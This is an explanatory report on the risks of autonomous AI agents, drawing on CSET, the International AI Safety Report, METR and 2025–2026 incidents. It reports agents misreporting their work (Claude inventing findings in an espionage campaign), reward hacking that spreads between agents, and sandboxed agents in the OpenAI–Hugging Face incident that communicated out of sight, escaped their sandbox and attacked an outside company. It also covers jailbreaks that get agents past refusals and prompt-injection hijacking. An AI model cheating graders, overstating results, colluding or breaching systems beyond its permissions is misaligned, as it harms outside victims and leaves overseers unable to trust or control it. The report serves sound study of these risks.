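# What policy and safety reports say about the risks of autonomous AI agents

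## What an AI agent is and how the reports assess it

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions towards a goal over several steps, with little or no human oversight. Oversight means people's ability to see what the system is doing, judge it and stop it in time. Most of today's agents rest on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they write and run code, browse the web, fill in forms and send messages. People were trying to build such systems long before large language models existed. In 1950 the information theorist Claude Shannon built a metal mouse that found its way through a maze by trial and error, and for decades programs have played board games without human help. Since 2023 developers have been turning general-purpose chatbots into agents, so software that used to give advice can now carry it out.

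Three reports take up that question for policymakers. In May 2024 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop for people from industry, academia, government and civil society. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer et al., 2024), published that October, is mainly a synthesis of the expert discussion. The participants focused on possible harms because they expected market forces to deliver the benefits, so the report does not weigh the two against each other.

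The other two reports are larger and have government backing. Countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the assessment. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) presented the work of 96 experts, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026 with guidance from over 100 experts, narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It left out bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, which the first edition had covered. Neither edition recommends specific policies. The CSET group do discuss guardrails,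 the technical and legal measures that limit what an agent does or determine who is responsible for it, but they offer this discussion only as a starting point.

### From language model to agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, so it can explain how to reserve a library book but cannot reserve one. Scaffolding is the software around the model that feeds it prompts and turns its outputs into actions in other systems.

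Suppose a user wants a particular book at a particular library branch. The scaffolding puts the request into a prompt, along with a description of the available tools, such as a web browser. The model outputs an action, such as opening the library's catalogue. The scaffolding converts that output into a browser command, then passes the resulting page back to the model as new input. The model might next search for the title, then click on a branch name. The cycle repeats until the agent finishes, gets stuck or reaches a limit on time or computation.

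Toner and colleagues point out that the scaffolding is usually simple. In 2023, small open-source projects such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI wrapped language models in this way and gave them goals instead of questions. The resulting agents mostly got stuck, but they showed that the step from generating text to taking action might be much smaller than people had assumed. Language models are useful for building agents because they have broad knowledge of the world, can follow instructions in ordinary language, have some skill at planning, and are familiar with the email, browsers and notes that people use to work on a computer.

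The loop also explains why long tasks are hard. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake will finish a twenty-step task only about 36% of the time. Because everything the agent reads becomes input to the model, an outsider can also try to take over the agent by planting instructions in a web page or an email. Researchers call this attack agent hijacking.

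### A sliding scale and a definition

There is no agreed point at which a program becomes an agent, and Toner and colleagues do not try to fix one. They propose four characteristics that a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

- Goal complexity: a more agentic system pursues complex, longer-term goals, or several different goals, where a less agentic one carries out single, explicitly defined tasks.
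- Environment complexity: it can operate in open-ended settings, with many possible states and actions and with consequences that are hard to model.
- Independent planning and adaptation: it works out its own route to the goal and changes course as circumstances change, where a less agentic system follows steps that someone has specified in advance.
- Direct action: it acts on its surroundings, physical or virtual, where a less agentic system gives a person information or advice to act on.

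Their example from computer security shows how the scale works. A chatbot that suggests tactics and code snippets to a human hacker scores low on direct action, because the hacker has to put the advice into practice. A system that can win a Capture the Flag contest by itself is further along the scale. In these contests, players break into deliberately vulnerable computers to find hidden data. The system does its own planning, but the contest is constrained and simplified, which lowers its scores for goal complexity, environment complexity and direct action. A system that takes one high-level instruction from an operator, then plans and carries out a real intrusion alone, is at the far end of the scale and scores high on all four measures.

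An agent can score high on direct action without robotic arms or wheels. Using only the internet, it can hire people through online platforms or order goods to a street address. Digital acts such as fraud or harassment also do real damage.

Bengio's 2025 report does separate AI agents from other systems. It defines an agent as a general-purpose AI that can make plans to achieve goals, adaptively perform tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment "with little to no human oversight". Much of this overlaps with the CSET scale, but the definition covers only general-purpose systems, which excludes the chess engines that Toner and colleagues place at the low end of their scale. It also makes the lack of oversight part of what an agent is.

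The second condition in the 2025 definition is awkward because it can make a product's status as an agent depend on its settings. A coding assistant that plans its own work but waits for a person to approve each command is more agentic than a chatbot on the CSET scale. Under the 2025 definition, it may not be an agent at all, but it could become one if its user turned approvals off, even with the same model and scaffolding. A definition is easier to write into a rule, but the scale better shows how a product can gradually become more autonomous as its settings change.

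### Where agents fit among the risks of AI

Both groups of experts see the risks of agents mostly as familiar risks in a new form. Toner and colleagues describe many of them as continuations of those that other AI systems already pose. Their list, which they call illustrative, names seven concerns that agents are likely to create or intensify: accidents; misuse; the allocation of responsibility for harm; data governance and privacy; fading skills, dependency and vulnerability among users; collusion between agents; and effects on labour.

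The 2025 Bengio report covers agents in its chapter on risk management, rather than giving them their own entry in the chapter on risks. They come first among six technical challenges that apply to many risks at once. (Others include developers' poor understanding of how their models work inside and the immaturity of safety tests.) With a chatbot, a person still runs the code, debugs it and fits it into a larger project. Companies build agents to remove that work, which makes applications faster and cheaper. But the person doing it would also have noticed a mistake or refused a harmful request. Removing that person therefore brings both the commercial benefit and the loss of oversight. Agents are listed as a general challenge because this loss contributes to misuse, accidents and, if capabilities advance far enough, loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and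 regaining it is extremely costly or impossible.

Agents do seem to amplify risks that already have their own categories, so evidence about agents is probably scattered among reports on fraud, hacking and software failure, where an investigator may not record whether an agent was involved. The reports also cover different risks. Privacy, for example, is on the CSET list but outside the scope that Bengio and colleagues set for the 2026 edition.

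### How far capability has moved

How much this matters depends on what agents can do, and the CSET report describes agents from an earlier period. During the workshop, participants asked an agent to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch in Washington, D.C., and it got both the title and the branch wrong. In one earlier attempt it had reserved the correct book at the wrong branch, and in another it had succeeded completely. Toner and colleagues concluded that agents were "not particularly useful today".

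Coding agents have improved quickly. On SWE-bench, a test of finding and fixing bugs in software, the best score rose from 2% in October 2023 to 26% by May 2024 and 42% by the end of 2024, according to Bengio's 2025 report. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could "reliably complete" some coding tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before.

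METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the same progress with a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes half the time. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced it in March 2025, when the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes and the horizon had been doubling roughly every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November 2026 that public models were quickly getting better at the skills that AI research needs, and that those skills were becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a faster doubling time of four months for METR's chart, and reports that an update the same month found some capabilities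 still growing exponentially. Over a year, the horizon grows a little more than threefold if it doubles every seven months and eightfold if it doubles every four.

In February 2026, the month in which the second International AI Safety Report appeared, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Beside the half hour in the report, that looks like a contradiction. It is not one, because "reliably" and "half the time" are different thresholds. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the measurement works. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and their times set the length; for the rest METR relies on expert estimates or on times from its quality checks. METR's staff then run the agent on the tasks and fit a curve for its chance of success, which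 in simplified form is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. To find the length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time, one moves back along the curve to shorter tasks, and the distance can be large. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, the 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. The 80% horizon was 25 minutes, a figure that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, passed on from METR's evaluation. That is close to the half hour in the 2026 report, so "reliably" there probably means something like four times in five. If the curve for Opus 4.6 falls off as GPT-5's did, a horizon of 12 hours at 50% corresponds to a little over two hours at 80%.

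The comparison is fairer at a fixed threshold. At 50%, the horizon of the best models rose from about 50 minutes in March 2025 to about 12 hours in February 2026. The later figure was very uncertain. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. The human times for long tasks were also more often estimated than measured. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours on that set of tasks were unreliable. The November update adds tasks that would take people far longer, and more open-ended ones.

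The trend is more certain than any single time horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying the horizon by a given factor may not always represent the same amount of progress, however. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks are barely harder for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily. The advance from under ten minutes to half an hour that Bengio and colleagues reported falls within the first range, so it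 was probably easier than it sounds, and the later gains were harder.

The time horizon measures tasks by how long they would take a person. Agents usually finish them several times faster, so it does not show how long an agent can run unattended. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check, so the measure does not describe work in general either. Both misreadings are common. One of the measure's main authors, in a note on its limits from METR (2026), reported that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The task in the CSET anecdote, reserving a library book through a website, is closer to visual computer use than to debugging, so the anecdote and the 12-hour figure are not directly comparable.

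Agents do worse on work that is hard to check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two that top Epoch's capability index, met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

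Which reliability threshold matters depends on the harm. A company that lets an agent pay its invoices needs nearly every payment to be right, and METR's note puts the bar for some critical tasks at 98% or higher. METR has too few tasks to measure time horizons at 99% reliability. An attacker can tolerate a much lower success rate if a failed attempt takes few resources and does not expose the attacker. Five independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, produce at least one success 97% of the time. Real attempts are less independent. METR found that on tasks near GPT-5's time horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would have helped only on the tasks with mixed results.

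## Misuse by people who direct or hijack agents

Misuse means deliberately causing harm, and people can misuse agents in two ways. A malicious user can use their own agent to harm someone, or an outsider can hijack an innocent person's agent and use whatever access that person has given it.

Toner and colleagues at CSET are mainly concerned with malicious users. Criminals already use AI to write scam messages and snippets of attack code, but people still have to run the operation. The group argue that once agents automate that work, people with little technical skill could carry out cyberattacks. Skilled attackers could leave agents to find and exploit weaknesses, which would further reduce the little time defenders have to react to an intrusion. Cheap agent labour could also expand scams that currently take too much human time.

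The evidence since then is much stronger for cyberattacks than for scams. Bengio and colleagues judged in 2026 that AI had probably contributed to the recent growth in phishing and deepfakes. But people can do much of that work with a chatbot or an image generator, so the growth is weak evidence that agents are being misused.

### Refusals in chat and in action

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but Bengio's 2025 report warned that a model that refuses a request in a chat window may still carry it out as an agent. Two studies from October 2024 had already measured this problem. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) gave agents 110 malicious tasks, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime, with simulated tools to prevent real harm. GPT-4o refused about half of them and Mistral Large 2 about 1%. Adding wording designed to defeat safety training cut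 GPT-4o's refusal rate to 14% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 85% to 17%.

*Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken as Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) used 100 harmful web browser tasks and found that agents often attempted requests that the same models refused as chatbots. After people reworded the requests, an agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of the 100, and one built on o1-preview attempted 63. This is likely because safety training consists largely of conversations, while an agent's input is full of tool descriptions and web pages, and because each step of a harmful project can look innocent on its own.

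Those models are now old, but records from 2026 suggest the same. The security firm Gambit found a server holding 28 chat sessions between Russian-speaking hackers and the coding agent Cursor, according to eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says*. The sessions covered ten target organisations over about six weeks. The journalist Raphael Satter reported that the agent refused a handful of times and that the hackers almost always got round the refusals. However, such records overstate how often safeguards fail, because an attacker who gives up after a refusal leaves no victims to investigate.

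### How much of an attack an agent can run

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems were automating more parts of cyberattacks but could not yet carry out an attack from start to finish without people, and nobody had reported such an attack. They attributed this limit to the difficulty of long sequences of steps, in which agents issued irrelevant commands, lost track of their progress and could not recover from simple errors without help.

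Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Copies of the agent worked on several targets in parallel, mapping networks, finding weaknesses, writing code to exploit them and sorting the stolen data by its intelligence value.

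Anthropic estimated from the volume and timing of the requests that the agent did 80–90% of the tactical work, but people made the main decisions. They chose the targets and gave approval before the agent exploited a weakness, used stolen credentials to go further into a network, or took data out. In one sequence, the agent worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes. The operators also had to check the results, because Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting credentials that did not work. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

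The best-documented case of 2026 suggests that an agent can do great damage despite making serious mistakes. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes a ransomware attack, in which an intruder encrypts a victim's data and demands payment. The security company Sysdig attributes the attack to an AI agent. The agent got in through an exposed server, searched it for passwords and keys, and moved to a separate production database. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, left a ransom note and deleted entire databases.

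Clark's best evidence that no person was at the keyboard is how the agent handled failure. When a login failed, it identified the likely cause and sent a 15-line correction 31 seconds later. Its code also had comments explaining why it picked each target, which human attackers seldom write in throwaway commands. But Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions and does not know where the agent got the database password. A person may well have supplied the password and chosen the victim.

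The agent also displayed the encryption key once and never saved it, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying the ransom. Claude's errors in the espionage campaign, by contrast, mostly delayed the attackers. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example from developer documentation, but it is also a live wallet, and Clark cannot tell whether the agent made up the address or the operator controls it.

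In the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), announced on 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's analysts say they believe Russian-speaking hackers carried out the first cyberattack in which AI ran every stage of the intrusion without human involvement. The hackers' system, which Google calls exploit_agent, watches for security fixes to widely used software, works out the flaw each fix reveals, then writes and launches an attack that exploits it, according to Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026). Data on the hackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets.

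Clark had already claimed a "first" in July, but for something narrower. The ransomware agent relied on publicly known flaws, one of them from 2021, while exploit_agent also automated the search for weaknesses. (An agent that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face that July also worked end to end, but it did so during security testing, as Moyo (2026), in *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack*, reported, and no attacker directed it.)

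The February judgement is therefore out of date in saying that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack and that agents could not recover from simple errors by themselves. Its observation that people usually stay involved has held up better. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed what it stole. Even exploit_agent needed someone to build it and give it access to AI models.

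### Skill, cost and time

The clearest test of the CSET claim about skill comes from a server where an attacker had been running Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. OALABS researchers recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from it, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*. The attacker often typed only vague requests and let Claude find exposed services, identify possible weaknesses and write code to exploit them. Anthropic's September report describes a lone hacktivist who broke into European political and media organisations, and a Chinese-speaking espionage group that included two undergraduates. Anthropic no longer treats an attack's sophistication as a reliable sign of who is behind it.

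Attackers still need some skill. After studying 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concluded that the ability to set up and coordinate agents now distinguishes dangerous attackers from the rest better than technical skill does. That barrier may not last, since anyone can download ready-made attack frameworks that do much of the coordination. The sample may also be skewed toward careless attackers, because investigators learn most from those who leave their servers open or use an account that a provider can inspect.

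In an October 2026 campaign, a hacker allegedly used agents to breach more than 100 companies' websites for what researchers estimate was about $5,000 in total, according to Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026). Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026), which appears to describe the same campaign, puts the number of websites attacked at over 1,200. Together, these figures work out to about $4 per attempt and $50 per breach, low enough that an attacker can afford a success rate of roughly one in twelve.

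Attacks are also getting faster. In one 2026 case, attackers used agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of credentials in under six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. A Russian espionage group that Anthropic tracked had agents check whether security products could detect its malware and rebuild it until they couldn't. Defenders have traditionally slowed attackers by publishing ways to recognise their tools, but this automation makes that much less effective.

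Otto reports that Google counted 22 zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) that attackers exploited in August 2026. The monthly count was 11 earlier in the year and averaged eight in 2025. The count does not show how many of those attacks involved AI, and better detection may explain part of the rise. Much of what AI produces for attackers is useless. After developers fixed two flaws in the programming language PHP on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most did not work. The new tools also leave conspicuous traces. Clark points out that agents often explain themselves in their code, which gives defenders something to look for.

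It is harder to establish whether agents have increased the total harm. Bengio and colleagues considered AI's part in data theft limited and probably secondary to other causes, and nobody can observe how many of these companies an attacker would have breached without agents. The ransomware victim had left a database exposed to the internet, which was dangerous long before agents existed. Agents let attackers try old flaws on every neglected system with little effort, so organisations that were once not worth an attacker's time may now become targets.

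### Hijacking someone else's agent

An attacker can hijack an agent without breaking into its owner's computer, by planting instructions in material the agent reads. Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message contains instructions to forward confidential files to a stranger. The model receives that message along with the user's request, and it cannot reliably tell which text is an instruction from the user and which is only material to read. If it follows the planted instructions, it acts with the user's permissions, so the email system treats the email as sent by an authorised user. The risk grows as an agent reads more untrusted material and has permission to do more, but both also make the agent more useful.

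Bengio and colleagues mention these attacks in their discussion of cyberattacks in 2026, but mainly treat hijacking as a reliability problem, alongside the mistakes agents make unprompted. Hijacking looks like a malfunction to the user, but it needs to be measured differently because an attacker causes it. An ordinary reliability test measures how often an agent fails on typical inputs, whereas an attacker looks for an unusual input that works and then reuses it.

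*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in January 2025, describes tests of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces, banks and travel services in which the agent does ordinary tasks while some of the data it reads contains malicious instructions. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while new attacks that NIST developed with British government testers succeeded 81% of the time. An agent that looks safe against old attacks may therefore be highly vulnerable to new ones.

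NIST also tried each attack repeatedly, and the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, nearly every attack would have succeeded within 25 attempts, so some of the attacker's goals must have been consistently harder to achieve than others.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and its reply to the user showed no sign of it. About 8,600 attempts succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

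Newer models are probably harder to hijack, but the contest's 0.5% can't be compared directly with NIST's 81%. NIST reported how often a polished attack succeeded, while the contest also counted the failed attempts made in developing an attack and required successful attacks to be concealed. Even a 0.5% success rate is not negligible for an agent that reads thousands of web pages, because 100 independent attempts at that rate would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

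Criminals already use the technique. In a case from Anthropic's September report, a Russian-speaking attacker planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, which then disclosed the credentials it held. These included several AI providers' API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. The attacker then targeted about thirty AI companies in four days with similar techniques, while using the stolen keys to run other attacks. Because the keys were stolen, someone else paid for the computing and the activity appeared to come from a legitimate customer.

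### What providers can and cannot stop

Companies that run models on their own servers can monitor customers' use for signs of an attack and close accounts. During a ten-day investigation of the espionage campaign, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them and warned the organisations affected. The intrusions had already begun, but the company could interrupt the campaign and describe it in detail because the agent's work had passed through its systems.

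Stolen API keys make it harder for providers to detect and ban attackers. A hacktivist described by Anthropic ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, switching between them to blend in with their owners' traffic. Closing an account also hurts the customer whose key was stolen. Each provider can also see only the activity on its own service. Because exploit_agent combined leading commercial models with models that the hackers hosted themselves, no single company could have watched the whole attack or ended it with a ban.

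Developers cannot monitor open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They also cannot withdraw a copy or suspend its user, and a user with some technical knowledge can train away the model's refusals. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), Epoch AI estimated in October that these models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. If the gap was about the same a year earlier, open-weight models had matched the closed models of September 2025, when Anthropic detected the espionage campaign, by about April 2026.

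The delay gives defenders time to use the strongest models to find and fix flaws before attackers have unmonitored tools of similar ability. It may protect them less than it appears to, because attackers do not seem to need the strongest models. Anthropic found no cyber misuse of its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos, among the cases in its September report. Stronger safeguards may explain that, but the attackers still broke into governments, airlines and technology companies using weaker models.

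## Malfunction and weakened oversight

An agent malfunctions when it causes harm by doing something that neither its developer nor its user intended. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 report describes an agent that exposed a user's private image by sending it to another company's tool. Such mistakes become more likely as tasks get longer, and they do more harm when nobody is monitoring the agent.

### Errors that add up

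At 95% accuracy per step, an agent has only a 36% chance of finishing a twenty-step task (0.95^20). That calculation assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake and that the steps fail independently, meaning that a failure at one step does not change the odds at any other. If the agent notices and repairs nine errors in ten, only 0.5% of steps end in a lasting error, and the chance becomes

0.995^20 ≈ 90%

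The agent makes just as many mistakes in the second case, so the whole improvement comes from repairing them. In a more detailed model from *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), survival over a long run also depends mainly on how often the agent detects an error and recovers. But mistakes tend to cluster. The same study cites data on a coding agent built on GPT-4, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit.

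Assuming that errors are independent is therefore a poor choice, and it can make agents look worse than they are. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked jobs that involved sending requests to other software. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the jobs when it did them separately. If errors were independent, it would be expected to complete about 35% of the full chains, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the difference comes from the grading, which checked only the final result and the earlier steps that later ones relied on. The rest is probably because a model that handles the early jobs in a chain tends to handle the later ones too. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent errors a useful baseline but not an established law. It finds that long runs tend to go either well or badly wrong, and that researchers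 cannot yet reliably predict which.

Agents also rarely asked for help in the runs they failed. Wan and colleagues counted 219 failed runs, excluding the 20-job chains that no model completed. The agent asked for clarification or reported that it was blocked in only seven of these runs. In the other 212, it submitted an answer that failed at least one check.

Researchers also disagree about whether the risk of failure changes during a task. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed a constant rate of failure for each minute that the task would take a person. An agent's 80% time horizon would then be about a third of its 50% horizon, but for GPT-5 it was less than a fifth. Ord has since concluded that the rate probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that time horizon data cannot show whether it does. If some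 tasks are harder than others, agents fail the hard ones early and the remaining runs are mostly on easy ones, so the failure rate appears to fall even if it is constant within every task. Repeated runs of the same task could distinguish between the two explanations, which would help a supervisor decide whether to concentrate on the early steps.

Better agents do not necessarily fail at fewer tasks, because people give them longer ones. Someone who trusted the first agent above with 20 steps might trust the improved one with 200. Its chance of success would then be 0.995^200, or about 37%, which is about the same as before, and it would take ten times as many actions before anyone checked its work. CNAS, a Washington think tank, reports in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (2026) that agents used to finish quickly with people meaningfully involved, but long autonomous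 runs are increasingly common. During long runs, the software condenses the record of earlier work to save space in the agent's memory. *The Horizon Gap* warns that this can remove safety instructions that have not come up since the start.

### Fewer people to catch a mistake

The reports' central argument is that agents are valuable because they need less human involvement, but that this leaves fewer people to catch a failure before it does harm. Bad advice from a chatbot does no damage until someone acts on it, and that person may notice the problem first. An agent that makes the same mistake may send a payment or delete a file before anyone notices. Developers cannot fix this like an ordinary bug, because customers buy agents to avoid checking every step.

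Toner and colleagues add that the checks are hard to place well. When an agent deals with payment systems and a company's internal processes, something can go wrong at many points. Its developer may be unable to guarantee how it will act or to explain afterwards why it acted that way.

An agent with less oversight can still do less harm, however, if it makes fewer errors. Suppose an agent makes 100 harmful errors in 10,000 actions and a reviewer catches 80 of them, so 20 get through. A better agent that makes only 10 errors in the same number of actions does less harm even if nobody reviews its work. But if its owner then gives it three times as much to do, 30 errors get through. The result depends on how much the workload grows and how attentive the reviewer was, and people who approve routine requests all day miss things. It also depends on whether the errors can be undone, since one deleted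 database may do more harm than dozens of badly worded emails.

### Failures among agents

Developers increasingly use multi-agent systems, in which several agents work together or affect one another. A lead agent might divide a literature review among several others and combine their findings. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2026 that one agent's error could spread to the rest, and that agents built on the same model could all fail in the same way. Three independent checkers that each miss 10% of errors would all miss the same one only 0.1% of the time, but the figure could be close to 10% if they share a model and its blind spots. Their report had little evidence of such failures in real use, but two studies from November 2026 have since tested how agents affect one another.

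*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

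Teams usually gave up more safety than single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less for the two weaker models. On a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance limiting misinformation against getting page views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing a team on a different task.

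Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each coder kept to its own part of the program, so teams were less likely to run the whole program on real data, notice that it missed patients and fix it. The gap averaged 24 points across the five models, but shrank to about four after accounting for whether a run included those three behaviours. The explanation held less well for the recommender, where it consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to give one coder authority over the safety of the whole system and have the manager write down the safety requirements. All the models were Anthropic's. The goals conflicted, and the teams' programs missed more patients but also cost less, so the study shows a change in priorities more than a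 loss of competence.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, spreads among agents. Across 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid set programming problems that included a faulty test, which only code written to fool it could pass. The instructions forbade such code. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, and 4% among those that had seen only honest work.

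Cheating spread even when the cheats were rejected. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. Agents can learn from a teammate's code both how to pass the test and what the system permits. Rejecting the code removes the permission, but they can still see how the cheat works. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

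Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Telling agents working alone that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests was enough to make 30 of 68 cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they show how readily cheating spreads but reveal much less about how often it starts in ordinary work.

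### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The clearest case outside a designed experiment happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit flaws in software. In its test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents with reduced safeguards, each supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

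Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat. Most had already obtained the hidden text by a shortcut, but they believed the scoring system would also check how they had found it. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the scoring system did not check this, so the attack did not help them.

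OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not realize that agents were communicating. Their repairs happened to erase the message board, and the company restarted the tests. Agents rebuilt the board by 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew the source, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came three days later. The company already had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

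The agents influenced one another much as agents did in Vaid's experiments. One wrote in its reasoning that attacking an outside company was unauthorised, and it paused. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing quickly joined in, although some agents that found the board refused to take part.

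Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. Their main counts are easier to trust than the details of what individual agents were trying to do.

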